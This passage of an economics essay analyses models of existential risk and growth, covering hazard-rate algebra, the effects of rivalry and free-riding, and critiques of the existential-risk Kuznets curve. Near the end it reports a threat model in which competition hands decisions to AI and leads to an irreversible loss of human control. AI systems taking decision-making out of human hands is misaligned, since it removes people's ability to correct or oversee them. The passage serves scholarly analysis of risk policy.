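| 2 | × 2.00 | × 0.57 | × 0.66 |

In the last row, doubling the speed reduces the risk by about a third because the planner cuts consumption by 43 per cent for as long as the acceleration lasts. Without that cut, the risk would have doubled. It is hard to imagine a government making such a cut to develop technology faster. The boundary stays at 1 until the planner begins to give up consumption.

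A high σ strengthens one step of the argument by making the hazard rate fall faster in the long run, but weakens the other by lowering the boundary for ζ, to 2 if σ is 3. When σ is high, further cuts in consumption quickly become more painful, so the planner responds less to a burst of extra risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that the boundary cannot bind if σ is at most 2 and α is at least −1, because their condition for survival to be feasible (β > α + ζ) already keeps ζ low enough.

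The result also depends on how far experiments can share safety measures. Suppose two experiments each carry a risk that society can halve by halving its consumption while they run. Society must make that sacrifice for two periods if the experiments run one after the other, but for only one if they run together. The assumption that experiments can share safety measures is reasonable for wastewater monitoring, which detects outbreaks early and so protects against many experiments at once, but wrong for safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy for itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that their formula exaggerates the advantage of running experiments together, and they conclude only that policy can widen the conditions under which acceleration helps.

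The planner's expectations may not help either. Faster growth always raises v when there is only state risk, but with transition risk it increases danger before it increases consumption, so v may rise or fall.

### The risk-minimising growth rate

In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the risk-minimising growth rate of technology is generally positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth both raises consumption and lowers cumulative risk, so there is no tradeoff between the two. They are responding to models in which stagnation is perfectly safe. They argue that if any risky technology already exists, further development can reduce risk by bringing forward either technical solutions or the wealth that makes people willing to pay for safety.

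2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, quotes a passage comparing state risk with transition risk. If the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth lowers state risk but raises transition risk, so the growth rate that minimises total risk can be finite. That rate is still positive as long as there is any state risk.

A simple version without policy shows why. Suppose state risk contributes a hazard rate h, and transition risk contributes T, which grows with the square of the growth rate g (ζ = 2). Over each one per cent of technical progress, total state risk is proportional to 1/g and total transition risk to g, so their sum is smallest when h and T are equal. Suppose technology now grows by 2 per cent a year and state risk contributes 0.1 per cent a year. If transition risk also contributes 0.1 per cent, the current growth rate is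 the safest. If it contributes 0.025 per cent, the safest rate is 4 per cent, and if it contributes 0.4 per cent, the safest rate is 1 per cent.

We can therefore rule out permanent stagnation as the safest path, because the safest growth rate is positive, but we still don't know whether the world should speed up or slow down. 2PM concludes that slowing down does not reduce long-term risk. That follows only if growth is currently below the safest rate. Whether it is depends on the sizes of h, T and ζ, which nobody has measured.

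### Time for safety research

Several economic models from 2026 apply the division between state and transition risk to AI, with transition risk renamed step risk. They add a stock of safety knowledge that grows with each month of research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) describes the two effects of slower development in such a model. AI developers spend more months at each level of capability, which adds state risk, but safety knowledge also has more time to grow before they reach the next level.

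The second effect can be much larger than the first. In the scenario Gan uses, AI advances in 18 months from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the developer first spends all its computing power on safety research and then follows the same path of development at the same speed, the probability falls to 8 per cent, even if safety research is only just productive enough to keep the monthly hazard under a fixed ceiling within the permitted delay of a year.

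The developer passes through each later level no faster than before, so shorter exposure explains none of this reduction. The risk falls because the developer reaches each level with more protection, the reverse of what happens in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a similar model and assumes that a year of safety research multiplies the hazard at every later level by about 0.36.

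These figures rest on guesses about how far safety research reduces risk, which Gan calls the central unknown. They also depend on what developers do with the extra time. If developers pause and use all their computing power to serve customers, they postpone step risk while state risk keeps accumulating, with no safety research to reduce either.

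## Where does the comparison with pollution fail?

The planners in Stokey's model and the 2024 risk model balance the same two quantities, so the algebra for pollution also applies to extinction. It is less clear that a real society facing a risk of extinction would behave like the planner, or that strict safety policy would leave technological growth unaffected.

### Learning from damage

Governments can respond to pollution after it has done harm, but nobody is left to correct the mistake after an existential catastrophe. People can see smoke, measure it and count the illnesses it causes. Rich countries, for example, cut the lead in petrol once its effects were better known. Many air pollutants also disperse soon after emissions stop, so a government that acts late can still undo part of the harm.

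Survival so far is also weak evidence that the risk is low. In the 2024 baseline simulation, humanity had about a 96 per cent chance of surviving from 1949 to the present. If the hazard rate had been ten times as high throughout, the chance would still have been about two in three. We can learn something about the hazard rate from near misses and smaller disasters, but we cannot measure it as we can measure sulphur dioxide.

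In the 2019 draft, Aschenbrenner conceded that the risk curve spans hundreds or even thousands of years and that nobody can easily test it. In one of the draft's simulations, thirty years of faster population growth, which drives economic growth in that model, raises the probability of survival from 19.3 to 20.8 per cent. Yet someone looking back even hundreds of years later would see only a higher hazard rate and would blame growth. A temporary boom that leaves no lasting gain lowers the probability of survival by 0.17 percentage points, but it also raises the hazard rate at first, so the two are hard to tell apart by their effect on risk while they are happening.

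The 2024 formulas show roughly how much such ignorance matters. Suppose the planner always believes that the hazard rate is a tenth of its true value. With the baseline parameters, safety efforts start later, and the long-run hazard rate at each level of technology is about six times as high as it should be, though it still falls at the same rate. The hazard rate still rises and then falls, its total over time is still finite, and acceleration is still beneficial, but humanity is much less likely to survive.

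An error that grows with technology does more damage than a constant one. If the factor by which the planner underestimates the risk doubles every time technology advances sixteenfold, the hazard rate stops falling. The total hazard over time would then no longer be finite, even if new dangers became only gradually harder to recognise.

### Who decides

Protection from extinction is a global public good, which benefits everyone, including those who contribute nothing, so each country has a reason to leave the expense to others. Carl Shulman, co-author of the $400 billion estimate mentioned earlier, thinks that imagining a single planner leaves out nearly all of the problem. In the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, two readers endorsed his criticisms.

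Shulman points out that a world that made decisions collectively would have no nuclear arsenals. After the SARS outbreak, it would have invested enough in surveillance, protective equipment and research to stop COVID-19. But even the largest countries contain only a fraction of the people at risk, and politicians think about their own terms of office. Countries may also accept global dangers because they fear being conquered, and Shulman argues that this fear can persist however rich they become.

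Free-riding and rivalry have different effects on the model. Neither Shulman nor the 2024 paper writes them into the equations, but a simple extension shows the difference. Suppose the world consists of N equal countries, and each counts only the harm to its own people. A country that raises its share kept, z, by one per cent gets all the extra consumption but raises the world's hazard rate by only β/N per cent. It therefore chooses z so that

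c^(1−σ) = βδv/N.

With 20 countries and the baseline parameters, the long-run hazard rate is about 11 times as high at each level of technology as it would be under a world planner. But the left side still shrinks as people get richer, so the hazard rate falls exponentially. This free-riding makes the hazard rate peak later and higher, but doesn't make survival impossible.

Now add rivalry. Suppose a country that raises z by one per cent also lowers its yearly chance of defeat by one hundredth of ω, and that its people would consider defeat as bad as extinction. The condition becomes

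c^(1−σ) + ωv = βδv/N.

As consumption grows, the first term vanishes but the second does not, so the hazard rate settles at Nω/β. With two rivals, β = 2 and ω = 0.1 per cent, that is 0.1 per cent a year forever, which makes catastrophe eventually certain. The hazard rate may still rise and then fall, but its total over time is infinite, so acceleration cannot improve the chance of surviving forever. Wealth does not solve this problem, but an agreement that removed the advantage of taking risks would.

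Pollution, too, depends on politics: in a growth model by Larry Jones and Rodolfo Manuelli, its path depends on how a society makes collective decisions. Rising incomes alone therefore do not guarantee Stokey's curve even for pollution.

Aschenbrenner agreed in 2019 that real societies probably do not devote the optimal amount to safety, and warned against reading the curve as a prediction for any particular country. He defended the planner's solution as a "democratic possibilities frontier", a limit on what even perfect institutions could achieve if the public is impatient. Someone who gives future generations full weight might want far more spending on safety, but voters would not accept it. On this view, an impatient public might have chosen some of the past century's rise in risk anyway. The argument shows that impatience alone need not rule out survival, but it gives no reason to think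 that governments will get close to the limit.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner are more explicit about this weakness in their 2024 paper. They write that bad policy can reduce or even reverse the benefit of acceleration, but that slowing technology lowers cumulative risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting. Rivalry could last. But a slowdown improves long-run survival only if the extra time itself makes the world safer, as it might if diplomats needed decades to negotiate arms control however fast technology advanced.

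### How far policy is from the optimum

The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk as of 2020. That is about one dollar in every 725,000 of world consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly underestimates safety efforts as they define them, because it leaves out consumption lost to regulation and measures that also serve other purposes.

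Shulman and Thornley nevertheless argue that policy is far from optimal, even at a conventional discount rate. They estimate that spending $400 billion would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a world population of eight billion, that is at most $50,000 for each present life saved in expectation. In the baseline simulation, a year of life is worth four times annual consumption per head, or about $36,000 at the world average, so $50,000 is the value of less than a year and a half of life. If the programme were a tenth as effective, it would cost at most $500,000 per life saved, which would still be worthwhile for anyone who could otherwise expect to live another 14 years.

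Charles Jones (2025) reached a similar conclusion about AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He found that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year could be justified without giving any weight to future generations.

These estimates do not fit the baseline simulation, in which the planner spends nothing on safety for another 25 years. They fit better with the much higher β that Trammell and Aschenbrenner derived from Shulman and Thornley's figures. But if large reductions in risk are already this cheap, the main obstacle is not that people are too poor to want them. Further growth might raise their willingness to pay but would not necessarily get governments to act on it.

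### Does safety policy slow technology?

In Stokey's model with constant technology, environmental regulation eventually stops growth. Regulation can't do this in the 2024 model, because technology advances at rate g however strict policy becomes. In an appendix, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that under some hazard functions the planner eventually stops consumption from growing, but even then technology keeps advancing.

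The omission matters more for extinction than for pollution. If growth stops in Stokey's model, pollution stays at a level the planner considers acceptable, but in the risk model, humanity survives only if technology keeps advancing fast enough.

Neither paper calculates what would happen if safety policy slowed technology, so the following is an inference from their formulas. Suppose technology grows at rate gz^φ, where z is the share kept and φ measures how strongly safety policy slows growth. If φ is 0, policy has no effect on the growth rate, as in the 2024 model. If φ is 1, halving z halves the growth rate.

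When σ exceeds 1, z eventually varies as A to the power −(α+σ−1)/(β+σ−1). Technology then grows as a power of time, t^k, with

k = (β+σ−1)/(φ(α+σ−1)).

Combining this with the earlier condition on k shows that survival is possible only if

φ < (β−α)(σ−1)/(α+σ−1).

With the baseline values, the limit is 1/3, so catastrophe is certain if halving the share kept slows technological growth by more than about a fifth. The hazard rate still rises and then falls, but it falls too slowly for its total over time to be finite, even though σ is above 1. A brief acceleration would then not change the chance of surviving forever.

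With β at 87, the limit is about 29, and the effect hardly matters because safety requires much smaller sacrifices. The result, like Stokey's abatement share, depends heavily on how cheaply society can reduce the harm.

Nobody has measured φ for policies that reduce existential risk. Companies have less reason to invent products that regulators will ban, and a society that gives up output has less to spend on laboratories. But some of the output it gives up may pay for research that advances technology. In the 2019 draft, safety work slows consumption technology because scientists move from the consumption sector to the safety sector. Survival is still possible when ε is only moderately above η, because a growing population supplies more scientists and safety technology grows faster than consumption technology. So slower innovation doesn't necessarily defeat the argument, but the 2024 model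 assumes that safety policy doesn't slow innovation at all.

### Thorstad's criticism

The philosopher David Thorstad examined Aschenbrenner's 2020 model in *High risk, low reward* (2023). The paper asks whether humanity is living through a "time of perils", when risk is high but will soon become very low. The answer affects the value of reducing risk now. Suppose that risk is 20 per cent a century during the dangerous period and 0.1 per cent afterwards. If the period lasts two centuries, Thorstad calculates that cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 times as much as the present century. If it lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth only 0.4 times as much as the present century.

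Thorstad considers the existential risk Kuznets curve one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but doubts that it works. In Aschenbrenner's model, consumption creates the risk, whereas people who think the risk is high mostly worry about technologies such as advanced AI and engineered pathogens. Technology cannot simply replace consumption in the proofs, because it is an input to production, including in the safety sector.

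Safety technology can also be dangerous. Thorstad gives the example of a system for deflecting asteroids, which someone could use to steer one towards the Earth. Moving scientists into safety research might therefore increase the risk. Thorstad also objects that real societies do not allocate resources optimally.

In a footnote to the 2024 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply to a 2022 version of this criticism. They say it concerns the earlier model and that they believe the new one is robust to it. They are right about the source of risk, because the new hazard rate rises directly with technology, even if consumption stays the same.

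The asteroid example is harder to answer. In the new model, giving up consumption always lowers the hazard rate, and because β exceeds α, it can always offset the danger from new technology. This is reasonable if the danger depends on how widely people use a technology, but less so if a single use is enough to cause a catastrophe. A participant in the online discussion of the 2019 draft argued that once people know how to build a dangerous AI system, it may not matter whether they build one or a hundred. Sacrifices by everyone else would then achieve little, and the model would no longer give a reason to expect either the hump or the finite total.

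The objection about optimal policy still applies, and the paper lists it among its own caveats. The dangerous period is also long in the new model. In the baseline simulation, the hazard rate takes roughly 1,200 years after its peak to fall to Thorstad's safe level of 0.1 per cent a century. Even with β at 87, reaching that level from today's assumed rate would take more than four centuries.

### Centuries of growth and decades of AI

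*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) studies transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. The revised version of April 2026 lists expected arrival dates of 2027, 2032, 2033, 2040 and 2047, the earliest of which comes partly from a separate 2024 forecast by Aschenbrenner. All five dates fall before the hazard rate peaks around 2049 in the baseline simulation, and therefore before the simulated planner has given up anything for safety.

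AI might also shorten the time over which risk rises and falls. Growiec and Prettner think that economic growth could approach the historical pace of computing hardware, 20 to 30 per cent a year. If technology in the 2024 model grew by 20 per cent a year instead of 2, the hazard rate would eventually halve every 17 years instead of every 173. That would require people to tighten safety policy ten times as fast. The calculation also leaves out any risk from developing AI.

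People might also lose the power to tighten safety regulation. Growiec and Prettner expect competition to push firms and governments into handing more decisions to AI, and they expect the resulting loss of control to be irreversible. Developers would therefore have to get the AI's goals right before that point, with no room for trial and error. If people no longer make the decisions, society may never reach the stage where it spends its wealth on safety, however rich AI makes it.

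Growiec and Prettner find that when society cannot reduce the risk of extinction to zero, a planner may prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. Their result depends on utility having an upper limit, as it does when σ is above 1. In the 2024 baseline, present consumption already provides two thirds of the maximum utility that wealth could bring. If AI offered unlimited wealth immediately and the alternative was consumption growth of 2 per cent a year, the planner would accept at most a 22 per cent chance of immediate extinction, leaving all other risks aside. The acceptable risk would be lower for a smaller gain in wealth.

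If utility had no upper limit, enough wealth could justify almost any risk short of certain extinction. In the Kuznets argument, the assumption that utility has a limit makes long-run survival possible. The same assumption also makes it less attractive to gamble on AI for the sake of wealth.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their result is not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies. Faster growth helps in their model partly because it brings severe regulation sooner, and they count bans on risky production processes among the ways to lower z. They recommend well-targeted measures that do little damage to technological progress in general. A decision not to build transformative AI would be targeted, but it could also mean giving up a large acceleration in growth. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous transformative AI is, which can't be determined from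 a hazard rate for technology as a whole.
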